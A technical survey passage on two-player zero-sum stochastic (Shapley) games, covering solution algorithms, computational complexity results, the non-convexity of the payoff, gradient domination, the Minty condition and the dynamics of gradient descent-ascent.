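The original, undamped method solves this game in two rounds, because player 1 has no choices and the method reduces to ordinary policy iteration. The counterexample depends on starting exactly at a tie. Badger and colleagues expect that this isn't essential, since the steps could also shrink towards a tie without passing it, but they haven't proved this. They do show that the starting point Filar and Tolwinski prescribed, a constant equal to the largest payment, fails in a similar game.

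### Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration

Badger and colleagues replace the line search with a simpler test. Their method, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), computes the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak estimate and checks its largest Bellman residual over all states. If that residual is at most $\gamma$ times the old estimate's, RCPI accepts the new estimate. If it is larger, RCPI may apply $T$ to the new estimate up to $m$ times, a limit set by the user, to bring the residual down. If $m$ applications aren't certain to suffice, RCPI discards the new estimate and takes one ordinary value iteration step from the old one.

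The residual is therefore multiplied by at most $\gamma$ in every round, as in value iteration, so RCPI cannot cycle. In the one-state game above, with $m=0$, RCPI accepts the jump from 0 to 12 because the residual falls from 3 to 2. It rejects the jump from 12 to 4, where the residual would still be 2, and moves to $T(12)=10$ instead. From there it reaches 8 within two more rounds.

Badger and colleagues timed the methods on randomly generated games with up to ten actions per player in each state. The large games had 200 to 1,000 states and discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999.

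| Method | Median time, small games (20–100 states) | Median time, large games |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 s | 253 s |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 s | Not run |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 s | 2.4 s |
| RCPI | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |

RCPI is about 110 times as fast as value iteration on the large games. It is no faster than the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method, which it repairs, but it is more reliable. On a set of inventory problems, in which an adversary perturbs the transition probabilities of a single decision-maker, the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method got stuck in a cycle in the worst case, and RCPI did not. Value iteration took a median of six and a half hours on the large inventory problems, against 85 seconds for RCPI. On a gambling problem in which rewards arrive only at the end of a long chain of states, RCPI was just twice as fast as value iteration.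 Its theoretical worst case is no better than value iteration's, so it could still be very slow when the discount factor is very close to 1.

### What a computer can output

The value can be irrational, as in the matching game, so an algorithm can't always output it as a fraction. Researchers in computational complexity instead study the tasks of approximating the value to within a given error and deciding whether it is at least a given fraction.

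Deciding how a game's value compares with a threshold can be much harder than approximating the value, since the two may be extremely close. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that this decision problem is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum such as $\sqrt{d_1}+\dots+\sqrt{d_n}$ is at most a given whole number. A computer can calculate the sum to any number of digits, but nobody has proved that a reasonable number of digits always settles the comparison. It is a long-standing open question whether the square-root sum problem even belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Etessami and Yannakakis also placed Shapley's games in the class FIXP, whose problems ask for a fixed point of a map built from basic arithmetic, maxima and minima. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) still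 listed the precise complexity as open.

Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, narrowed the range of possible complexity for games with simultaneous moves and no discounting, in which player 1 tries to reach a target state or maximize the long-run average payment. They showed that the decision problem is also at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of telling whether a short program of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. The approximation problem, by contrast, is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. It is therefore unlikely to be as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

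Near-optimal policies in such games may need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponentially many digits, which had ruled out simply guessing a policy and checking it. Asadi and Chatterjee prove the same TFNP result for discounted games whose discount factor is doubly exponentially close to 1.

### Games in which players take turns

Much of the progress on algorithms concerns turn-based games, a special case of Shapley's model in which only one player has a choice in each state. Every local game then has a single row or a single column, so its value is its largest or smallest entry and neither player needs to randomize. If the numbers that define a turn-based game are fractions, its value is a fraction too, so an algorithm can output it exactly.

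Hansen and colleagues gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for these games when the discount factor is fixed. They studied strategy iteration, the turn-based counterpart of Hoffman–Karp, and proved that with $n$ states and $m$ actions in total it stops after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

rounds. The proof combines two facts. Each round multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most $\gamma$, as in value iteration. And a policy's loss is at least the largest shortfall of any one of its actions, measured against the true values, and at most $n/(1-\gamma)$ times that shortfall. Once the distance has fallen by more than that factor, the worst action of the earlier policy can no longer be in use, and it never comes back. At least one of the $m$ actions therefore drops out every $O\big(\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\tfrac{n}{1-\gamma}\big)$ rounds. The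 argument relies on there being finitely many actions to eliminate, and it does not carry over to simultaneous moves, where the players must find exact probabilities.

The bound is useful for $\gamma=0.9$ but not for $\gamma=1-2^{-50}$. Friedmann and Fearnley showed that strategy iteration can take exponentially many rounds if the discount factor is part of the input. Such cases seem to be rare. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) proves that, in turn-based games without chance moves, a variant of strategy iteration runs in expected polynomial time after small random changes to the data.

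### The algorithms of autumn 2026

For decades, no one knew whether the exponential dependence on the discount factor could be avoided. Three results from autumn 2026 were large advances, but only one covers simultaneous moves.

*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, produced by an unreleased internal model, that solve 372 open problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for several kinds of turn-based game. Around the same time, Soleymani and Farina found a quasipolynomial algorithm for contractions in the maximum norm. Shapley proved that his operator is such a contraction, so this algorithm also applies to games with simultaneous moves. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) then gave a polynomial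 algorithm for turn-based games with a fixed number of random positions, states where chance picks the next move.

| Algorithm | Moves | Output | Bound on the running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In turns | Which states have a nonnegative long-run average | $2^{O((\log L)^2)}$ for an input of length $L$ |
| Soleymani and Farina | Simultaneous | Values to within $\varepsilon$ (exact values in turn-based games) | $\big(\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^{O(\log^2 S)}$ for $S$ states |
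| Lu and colleagues | In turns, $k$ random positions | Exact values and optimal policies | $N^{O(2^k)}$ for a game of size $N$ |

Quasipolynomial growth lies between polynomial and exponential. For an input of length $L = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants, $2^{(\log_2 L)^2}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^L$ is about $10^{301}$. These algorithms show how the difficulty grows with input length, but they don't replace policy iteration in practice.

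OpenAI's algorithm solves games with long-run average payments. It also matters for discounted games because Andersson and Miltersen had proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for either kind of turn-based game yields one for the other, even when the discount factor is part of the input.

Unlike value iteration, Soleymani and Farina's algorithm keeps a box that contains the fixed point, with one dimension per state. In every round it moves one face of the box inward in each dimension, by an eighth of the box's width, so the box shrinks geometrically whatever the discount factor. The hard part is choosing the face so that the fixed point stays inside. To do this, the algorithm splits the states into two halves, freezes the estimates for one half while it solves the other, and combines the two solutions. The result is reliable only when the fixed point lies very close to a face, so the algorithm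 repeats the procedure on many different boxes and takes a majority vote.

The algorithm outputs approximate values. Playing optimally in the local games defined by these values gives approximate equilibrium policies, because the Bellman residual bounds the duality gap of such policies. To make the gap smaller than $\varepsilon$, the values must be accurate to roughly $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, and the running time depends on that accuracy only through its logarithm. A computer can therefore find an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of Shapley's simultaneous-move games in quasipolynomial time. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is an open problem.

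Discounting makes it easy to get optimal policies from the values. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, show that in turn-based games with long-run average payments and no chance moves, finding optimal policies from the exact values is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game. In October 2026 they still described finding a polynomial algorithm for these games as a major open problem. Lu and colleagues' result includes one, as the case $k=0$. Their method keeps a policy for each player, computes what each policy guarantees, and halves the difference between the two guarantees in every round, again whatever the discount factor. It then handles the random positions one at a time, solving for the unknown value of each. Each additional random position doubles the exponent in the running time, and in a typical stochastic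 game every state involves chance.

### When the rules come as samples

Between full knowledge of the rules and learning from play lies an intermediate case, in which a computer can't read the transition probabilities but can draw as many random next states as it likes for any state and action. *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* settled the cost for turn-based games in 2020. About

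$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for each state and action are enough to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, and no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. With payments between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 100,000 samples per state and action for $\gamma=0.9$, and 100 million for $\gamma=0.99$. Players who learn from play can't choose which state to sample, and in Shapley's games they can't choose the opponent's action either.

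## Why is the game not convex, and what structure makes up for it?

In a matrix game, the expected payoff $x^\top My$ is linear in each player's probabilities when the other player's strategy is fixed. Most convergence theorems for gradient methods with two opposed players assume something slightly weaker, that the payoff is concave in the maximizer's policy and convex in the minimizer's. Concavity means that a mixture of two policies gives at least the average of their payoffs, and convexity means that it gives at most the average. Both properties can fail in Shapley's games as soon as a second round is possible.

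### The policy gradient

A policy matters every time play visits a state, so its gradient depends on how often that happens. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of starting states, and let

$$n^{x,y}(s)=\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\Pr(s_k=s)$$

be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$. Let $Q^{x,y}(s,a)$ be what player 1 can expect if it picks $a$ in state $s$ now and follows $x$ afterwards:

$$Q^{x,y}(s,a)=\sum_b y(b\mid s)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V^{x,y}(s')\Big].$$

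The policy gradient is the product of the two:

$$\frac{\partial V(x,y)}{\partial x(a\mid s)}=n^{x,y}(s)\,Q^{x,y}(s,a).$$

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) states this formula for a single learner. It carries over to games because a player whose opponent keeps a fixed policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) notes. Player 2's gradient has the same form, with the average taken over player 1's actions. $Q^{x,y}(s,a)$ gives the payoffs of player 1's actions in the local game built from $V^{x,y}$. A gradient learner therefore plays a matrix game in each state and takes larger steps in states that come up more often.

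In the example game, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which player 1 and player 2 pick A. Play visits the state $1/(1-pq/2)$ times on average. For player 1, A is worth $q(1+V/2)$ and B is worth $1-q$. Raising $p$ moves probability from B to A, so the derivative is the number of visits times the difference between the two. At $p=q=1/2$ that is $\tfrac87\times(\tfrac{9}{14}-\tfrac12)=\tfrac{8}{49}$. For general $p$ and $q$, the derivatives are

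$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p}=\frac{h(q)}{(1-pq/2)^2},\qquad\frac{\partial V}{\partial q}=\frac{h(p)}{(1-pq/2)^2},\qquad h(u)=-1+\tfrac52u-\tfrac12u^2.$$

Between 0 and 1, $h$ changes sign once, from negative to positive, at the equilibrium probability 0.4384. Player 1 wants to pick A more often whenever player 2 picks it more than 43.84% of the time, and player 2 wants to pick A less often whenever player 1 picks it more often than that.

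### Why the payoff is neither concave nor convex

If player 2 always picks A, player 1's expected total is $V(p,1)=p/(1-p/2)$, which is 0 at $p=0$, about 0.667 at $p=0.5$ and 2 at $p=1$. A concave function with the same endpoint values would be at least 1 at $p=0.5$, so player 1's expected total is not concave in $p$.

The payoff bends this way because player 1 needs a match on A twice over, once to collect the payment and once to get another round. Written as a sum over rounds, the total is

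$$p+\frac{p^2}{2}+\frac{p^3}{4}+\dots,$$

and each round contributes a higher power of $p$. Player 2's side fails in the same way. If player 1 picks A with probability 0.2, the total is 0.8 at $q=0$, 0.526 at $q=0.5$ and 0.222 at $q=1$. Convexity in $q$ would need a midpoint of at most 0.511.

The payoff can fail to be concave even if play never returns to the same state. Suppose a single player earns 1 only if it chooses correctly in two successive states, which it does with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its expected payoff is $x_1x_2$, which is 0 when both probabilities are 0 and 1 when both are 1, but only 1/4 halfway between, where a concave payoff would be at least 1/2. Agarwal and colleagues also use a small one-player decision process to prove that the payoff need not be concave. The difficulty therefore comes from the sequence of states and arises even without a learning opponent.

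Because the game is not convex, the average of past policies can earn a different payoff from the average those policies earned. If player 1 alternates between $p=0$ and $p=1$ while player 2 always picks A, player 1 earns 1 on average, but the average policy, $p=0.5$, earns only 0.667. In a matrix game the two payoffs would be equal.

### Gradient domination

Concavity helps a gradient learner because the gradient at any point gives an upper bound on how much the learner can still gain. If $f$ is concave and $x^\dagger$ is its best point, then $f(x^\dagger)-f(x)\le\nabla f(x)\cdot(x^\dagger-x)$, so a point with no uphill direction is a global maximum.

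In Shapley's games, the slope can understate the gain, but only by a bounded factor. Fix player 2's policy $y$ and let

$$G_1(x,y)=\max_{\bar x}\,(\bar x-x)\cdot\nabla_xV(x,y)$$

be the most that player 1 could gain if the payoff continued in a straight line at its current slope. Let $x^\dagger$ be a best response to $y$, and let $d^{x^\dagger,y}(s)=(1-\gamma)\,n^{x^\dagger,y}(s)$ be the share of discounted time that play spends in $s$ under that response. Then

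$$\max_{x'}V(x',y)-V(x,y)\;\le\;\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,G_1(x,y),\qquad C=\max_s\frac{d^{x^\dagger,y}(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

This property is called gradient domination, and $C$ is the mismatch coefficient. The coefficient is large if the best response spends much of its time in states where play rarely starts.

The proof by Agarwal and colleagues compares two sums over states. Let the advantage of an action be $A(s,a)=Q^{x,y}(s,a)-V^{x,y}(s)$, the amount by which picking $a$ once beats following $x$. The true gain from switching to $x^\dagger$ is the sum of the advantages of the actions that $x^\dagger$ takes, weighted by how often $x^\dagger$ visits each state. It is therefore at most

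$$\sum_s n^{x^\dagger,y}(s)\,\max_aA(s,a).$$

The straight-line gain can be worked out one state at a time, and it is

$$G_1(x,y)=\sum_s n^{x,y}(s)\,\max_aA(s,a).$$

The sums differ only in their weights. The ratio of the weights in any state is at most $n^{x^\dagger,y}(s)/\rho(s)$, because counting only the starting visit already gives $n^{x,y}(s) \ge \rho(s)$. The largest value of this bound is $C/(1-\gamma)$.

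With one state, the comparison is exact. At $p=0$ and $q=1$ in the example, the slope is 1, so linear extrapolation gives a gain of 1. The true gain is 2, because the best response keeps the game going for two rounds on average instead of one. With ten states, uniform starts and $\gamma=0.9$, the factor can be as large as 100.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) independently reaches a similar conclusion. It shows that the objective has no suboptimal stationary points if the class of available policies is closed under policy improvement.

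Gradient domination is enough for a player who learns against a fixed opponent. Agarwal and colleagues proved that projected gradient ascent, with exact gradients and payments between 0 and 1, finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best response after about

$$\frac{64\,\gamma\,S\,A\,C^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. For ten states, two actions, $C=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 12 trillion steps. The same paper gives a far better bound for natural policy gradient, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its advantage. That method needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, or 2,000 here, whatever the number of states and the mismatch coefficient.

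A stronger property, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, bounds the gain by a multiple of the squared slope, and it usually makes gradient methods converge at a linear rate. Shapley's games do not always have it. In the example, at $p=0$ and $q=0.44$, player 1's slope is 0.0032 and its possible gain is 0.0041, about 400 times the squared slope. This ratio grows without limit as $q$ falls towards 0.4384. Zeng and colleagues obtain a condition of this type by adding entropy regularization, a bonus for random play that slightly changes the game.

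### A straight line in other coordinates

There is a simple reason why a bent payoff has no false summits. The payoff is linear in how often the player takes each action, even though it is not linear in the probabilities. In the example, let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the expected numbers of times player 1 picks A and B before the game ends. Then

$$V=q\,\lambda_A+(1-q)\,\lambda_B,\qquad \lambda_A+\lambda_B=1+\tfrac q2\,\lambda_A.$$

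By the second equation, the expected number of rounds is one plus the expected number of continuations. With $q=1$, the payoff is $\lambda_A$, which runs from 0 to 2 as $p$ runs from 0 to 1. Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, call this property hidden convexity and derive gradient domination from it.

Switching both players to these coordinates does not recover the convex theory, because each player's range of possible frequencies depends on the other's policy. Player 1 can pick A twice on average if player 2 always picks A, but at most once if player 2 always picks B. The standard minimax theorems assume that each player's set of choices is fixed in advance.

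### When every stationary point is an equilibrium

A stationary point is a pair of policies at which neither player has a direction of improvement, and in general it need not be an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, player 2 chooses $y$ in the same range, and player 2 pays player 1 $(x-y)^2$. At $x=y=1/2$ both derivatives are zero, so two gradient learners would stop there, although player 1 could collect 1/4 by moving to either end. If the players can't randomize, this game has no equilibrium, because player 1 can guarantee only 0 and player 2 can't hold player 1 below 1/4.

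In Shapley's games neither problem arises if every state has a positive starting probability. Shapley's theorem guarantees an equilibrium without using convexity. At a stationary point, $G_1$ and its counterpart $G_2$ for player 2 are both zero, so by gradient domination neither player can gain on average over the starting states by changing policy alone. Each player has a best response that is at least as good as the current policy from every state, so a zero average gain means a zero gain from every state, and the duality gap is zero.

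The same reasoning bounds the duality gap at approximate stationary points, where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are small. The gap is at most $\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s)}(G_1+G_2)$, where $C$ is the larger of the two players' mismatch coefficients. Given the gradient, $G_1$ and $G_2$ are easy to compute, because the best direction in each state moves all probability to the best action.

Daskalakis and colleagues define a single coefficient for the whole game. For each policy of the opponent, they find the best response with the smallest mismatch. The coefficient is the largest of these mismatches over all opponent policies and both players. Bounding it is a weaker condition than bounding how often every pair of policies visits each state. In their five-state example, play never starts in one of the states and reaches it only if both players pick the wrong action. The stricter measure is therefore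 infinite, but their coefficient is finite because play never reaches that state if at least one player is best-responding.

### What goes wrong in states that play rarely reaches

If some states have no starting probability, a tiny gradient may only mean that the player hasn't found the rewards. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of $H+2$ states, where only one of four actions leads forward, the only reward lies at the far end, and $\gamma=H/(H+1)$. If $H=600$ and the player gives the forward action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the length of the gradient is below $10^{-71}$, but the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum. The gradients here are exact, so taking more samples would not help. The mismatch coefficient is infinite in this corridor, so the inequality gives no guarantee.

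The choice of parameters can also make the gradient small where a large gain is possible. Many learners set their probabilities by a softmax, $x(a\mid s)\propto e^{\theta(s,a)}$, and adjust $\theta$. The gradient then carries an extra factor $x(a\mid s)$. In the example, with $q=1$ and $p=0.001$, the slope in $p$ is about 1 but the slope in $\theta$ is about 0.001, so a player who has almost stopped using a good action is slow to take it up again. Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact softmax gradient ascent eventually reaches the optimum if every state has a positive starting probability, but they gave no rate and conjectured that convergence can be exponentially slow. Adding a penalty on small probabilities makes the number of steps polynomial.

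### The Minty condition

Gradient domination identifies the points where learning may stop, but it doesn't show that two players who adjust at the same time ever reach one. Finding such points is PPAD-hard for general problems, as Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2025) recall in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely. Convergence proofs therefore need some further property of the game.

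The usual choice concerns the direction in which the players move. Write $z=(p,q)$ for a pair of policies and

$$F(z)=\Big(-\frac{\partial V}{\partial p},\;\frac{\partial V}{\partial q}\Big),$$

so that GDA steps along $-F$. The Minty condition requires a point $z^\star$ such that

$$F(z)\cdot(z-z^\star)\ge0\qquad\text{for every }z.$$

Geometrically, the direction of movement never points away from $z^\star$, wherever the players are. A stationary point satisfies a similar inequality, $F(z^\star)\cdot(z-z^\star)\ge0$, but with $F$ evaluated only at $z^\star$. With several actions and states, $z$ lists all the probabilities and $F$ lists all the derivatives, with the same signs.

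The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976, shows what the condition is for. Each player takes a trial step to $\tilde z$, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to step from the original point $z_t$. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, then

$$\|z_{t+1}-z^\star\|^2\le\|z_t-z^\star\|^2-(1-\eta^2L^2)\,\|z_t-\tilde z\|^2-2\eta\,F(\tilde z)\cdot(\tilde z-z^\star).$$

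Under the Minty condition, the last term cannot increase the distance. With $\eta<1/L$, every step then brings the players closer to $z^\star$, by an amount that depends on the length of the trial step. The distance can't fall below zero, so the length of the trial steps must shrink to zero, and when a trial step has length zero, the players are at a stationary point.

The condition fails in the example. At $p=1$ and $q=0.9$, the derivatives are 2.793 in $p$ and 3.306 in $q$, and the displacement from equilibrium is $(0.5616,\,0.4616)$. Hence

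$$F(z)\cdot(z-z^\star)=-2.793\times0.5616+3.306\times0.4616\approx-0.043.$$

Player 1's pull away from equilibrium slightly outweighs player 2's pull towards it. No other choice of $z^\star$ satisfies the condition either, because any point that satisfies it is a stationary point (Minty's lemma), and the game's only stationary point is its equilibrium.

The violation is not confined to the edge of the square. Since $h$ is a quadratic with one root at $p^\star=0.4384$, the inner product simplifies to

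$$F(z)\cdot(z-z^\star)=\frac{(p-p^\star)(q-p^\star)(q-p)}{2\,(1-pq/2)^2}.$$

It is negative when, for instance, both players pick A too often and player 1 does so more than player 2. Close to equilibrium, it is negative in exactly half of all directions, but the violation is tiny because it shrinks with the cube of the distance to equilibrium.

### The ratio game

Daskalakis and colleagues had already found such a failure in a ratio game, a type of game that von Neumann studied in 1945. Its payoff is

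$$V(x,y)=\frac{x^\top Ry}{x^\top Sy},$$

where $R$ holds the payments and $S$ the probabilities that play stops. This is a stochastic game with a single state, and the example game belongs to the class, with a stopping probability of 1/2 after A, A and 1 after every other pair.

In the paper's game, only the minimizer's action affects stopping. The minimizer's first action stops play with probability $s$, and the second stops it for certain. In the unique equilibrium, both players use their second action, and the value is 0. With the values in the paper's plots, $s=0.3$ and a small payment of 0.1, the violation at the opposite corner is much larger than in the example game.

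| | One-round matching game | Example game | Ratio game of Daskalakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who affects stopping | Nobody | Both players together | The minimizer |
| Point checked | Any | $p=1$, $q=0.9$ | Both always use their first action |
| $F(z)\cdot(z-z^\star)$ | 0 | −0.043 | −7.1 |
| Violation arbitrarily close to equilibrium | No | Yes | No |

Extragradient may still converge when the Minty condition fails, but the proof that relies on the condition no longer applies. Daskalakis and colleagues started extragradient at the corner where the condition fails, with a learning rate of 0.01, and it converged readily. It also converged, though more slowly and with oscillations, in a second ratio game, found by random search, that violates the condition even near its equilibrium. They concluded that a convergence proof without the condition would probably need new tools.

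Anagnostides and colleagues show that deciding whether the condition holds is coNP-complete in general, which makes an efficient test unlikely. When the condition holds, their algorithm is fast, with a running time that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. When it fails, the algorithm returns either an approximate stationary point or a proof that the condition is violated, with no guarantee of which. Weaker conditions are enough for some stochastic games. *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) allows each player's part of $F$ to be rescaled by a bounded positive factor. This covers the ratio game of Daskalakis and colleagues, where only one player controls the transitions, but the paper's theorem does not cover games like the example, where both players do.

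### Why these games are a good test of learning methods

The example shows how little it takes to leave the convex theory behind. Let the game continue after A, A with probability $c$ instead of 1/2. The inner product becomes

$$F(z)\cdot(z-z^\star)=\frac{c\,(p-p^\star)(q-p^\star)(q-p)}{(1-cpq)^2},$$

where $p^\star$ is the equilibrium probability for that $c$. At $c=0$ the game is the one-round matching game, the expression is zero everywhere, and the Minty condition just holds. For any positive $c$, however small, it fails. A researcher can therefore start from a matrix game, where the behaviour of gradient methods is well understood, and change a single number.

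The game always has a value, so the learning target is well defined. The duality gap of any pair of policies is easy to compute by solving two ordinary Markov decision processes. In a general problem with neither convexity nor concavity, a method may fail because no equilibrium exists or because it stops at a stationary point that is not an equilibrium. Neither can happen in Shapley's games with full coverage of the states, so if exact gradient learners do not converge there, the cause must be how the two players react to each other.

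Kalogiannis and colleagues study a harder class, convex Markov games, in which a player's payoff can be any concave function of how often it takes each action in each state. For example, a player may want to spread its visits evenly across states. Such a payoff can't be split into an immediate payment and a future value, so the Shapley operator and value iteration can't be used. Gradient domination still holds, with a factor of $2\sqrt2/((1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s))$. Shapley's games lie between matrix games and this class, and learners in them can use both the value of each state and gradients of the whole payoff.

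The assumption that play can start in every state suits a simulator but is unrealistic for a player who must reach distant states through its own play. The theory above also gives each player a separate probability for every action in every state, whereas practical systems often use neural networks that cannot represent every policy. Success in Shapley's games therefore doesn't show that a method will work in larger applications, though failure is a clear warning. The games remain a standard setting for such work, and *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (October 2026) uses them to study whether the players' current policies converge.

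## What happens when both players follow their own gradients?

If the equilibrium requires both players to randomize, two equally fast gradient learners circle around it and drift outward. If one player learns more slowly, that player stays near equilibrium, but its opponent does not. A bonus for random play can bring both players to a point close to equilibrium.

### Equal speeds in a matrix game

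In the one-round matching game, let $u=x-\tfrac12$ and $v=y-\tfrac12$ measure how far each player is from a fair coin. The expected payment is $\tfrac12+2uv$, so one step of gradient descent-ascent (GDA) gives

$$u'=u+2\eta v,\qquad v'=v-2\eta u.$$

The cross terms cancel when we square and add:

$$u'^2+v'^2=(1+4\eta^2)(u^2+v^2).$$

Each step moves the pair of policies at a right angle to the line joining it to the equilibrium, so the pair ends up farther away. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by 2% per step. One full turn around the equilibrium takes about 32 steps, in which the distance nearly doubles. With a smaller learning rate, the distance still grows, but more slowly.

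Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral eventually reaches the edge. Projection can bring the pair of policies closer to equilibrium, but it leaves them on the edge, at least 1/2 away from equilibrium. From then on, the duality gap, which is $|u|+|v|$ in this game, never falls below 1/2. Only the players' average policies approach the fair coin. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, 2018) proved more generally that if a matrix game has an equilibrium that uses every action, policies that start anywhere else do not converge to it, even with exact gradients and a learning rate that shrinks to zero. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) had already proved that the iterates diverge when the variables are unbounded.

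Unequal learning rates don't fix this. With rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, one step multiplies the area of any small patch of starting points by $1+4\eta_1\eta_2$, so the patch can't shrink to a point. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, use this kind of argument to show that no schedule of non-negative steps converges in unconstrained games. They also found a schedule that does converge, in which player 1 moves forward while player 2 moves backward, and they swap in the next step. Each step alone can move the players away from equilibrium, but in the matching game the two together multiply their distance from it by $1-4\eta^2$. The proofs cover payoffs that are concave for one player and convex for the other, but the payoffs in Shapley's games are not.

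The order of the steps also matters. Xue and Bailey (2026), in *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent*, compare GDA to a computer simulation of a planet's orbit. With infinitely small steps, the motion is exact and stays at a constant distance from equilibrium, while the crudest simulation method adds energy at each step. If the players take turns, with player 2 reacting to player 1's new policy, the errors cancel over a full cycle. The players then stay on a bounded loop, neither converging to equilibrium nor drifting away from it.

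### Equal speeds in a stochastic game

Suppose a stochastic game has an equilibrium $(x^\star,y^\star)$ in which both players give every action a positive probability in every state. No action of player 1 can earn more than the local value against $y^\star$. None can earn less either, because $x^\star$ uses all of them and would then fall short of the local value. Every action is therefore optimal, and every policy of player 1 earns exactly the value of the game against $y^\star$. The same holds for player 2 against $x^\star$:

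$$V(x,y^\star)=V^\star=V(x^\star,y)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.$$

A payoff that doesn't change with $x$ has no slope and no curvature in $x$. Both players' own second derivatives vanish at the equilibrium, and only the cross derivatives remain. If $u=x-x^\star$ and $v=y-y^\star$ are small, then

$$V(x,y)\approx V^\star+u^\top C\,v,$$

where $C$ is the matrix of cross derivatives. To this order the stochastic game is a matrix game, and GDA behaves as it does there. Along each pair of directions that $C$ links with strength $\sigma$, the distance to equilibrium grows by the factor $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\sigma^2}$ per step.

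In the example game, where play continues with probability 1/2 after A, A, both players pick A with probability $p^\star=0.4384$ at equilibrium. The cross derivative there is

$$\frac{\tfrac52-p^\star}{(1-{p^\star}^2/2)^2}\approx2.523.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+0.2523^2}\approx1.031$, so the distance more than doubles over a full turn of about 25 steps. The step from $p=q=1/2$ increased the distance from 0.087 to 0.090, and the duality gap fell from 0.167 to 0.154 only because of where the players were on their loop.

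A local analysis leaves open whether players who start far away could still arrive. In the example they can't. Recall that the gradients are $h(q)$ and $h(p)$ divided by the same positive number, with $h(u)=-1+\tfrac52u-\tfrac12u^2$. Define

$$\psi(u)=\int_{p^\star}^{u}h(t)\,dt,$$

which is zero at equilibrium and positive elsewhere. It is also convex between 0 and 1, so it lies above its tangents. If the players use learning rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, the first-order changes in

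$$\frac{\psi(p)}{\eta_1}+\frac{\psi(q)}{\eta_2}$$

cancel exactly, and convexity makes what is left positive. The sum therefore rises with every step, except when projection holds a player at the edge, where the sum is far above zero. It can never tend to zero, whatever the starting point and however unequal the two constant rates.

Averaging is less reliable here than in a matrix game. If both players circle the equilibrium forever at a distance of 0.2, each player's average probability of A settles about 0.005 below its equilibrium value, because the gradients are nonlinear.

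The rotation occurs because the equilibrium strategies mix several actions. Xue and Bailey point out that if an equilibrium uses only some of the actions, the players' behaviour near it depends on the smaller game with only those actions. If each player has a single best action whatever the other does, GDA converges to the equilibrium without rotating.

### One slow player and one fast player

In 2020, Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first explicit convergence guarantee for independent policy gradient in Shapley's games. Their method is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), except that the minimizing player, player 2, uses a much smaller learning rate than player 1. Both players estimate their gradients with REINFORCE and choose actions at random a small fraction of the time.

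In the example, the sum $\psi(p)/\eta_1+\psi(q)/\eta_2$ stays nearly constant over a turn when the learning rates are small, so a wide swing of the fast player corresponds to a narrow swing of the slow one. In the long run, player 1's probability of A swings between 0 and about 0.9, while player 2's hardly changes.

| Player 1's learning rate relative to player 2's | Largest error in player 2's probability of A | Most player 1 could earn above the value |
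|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 times | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The proof for general games rests on the function

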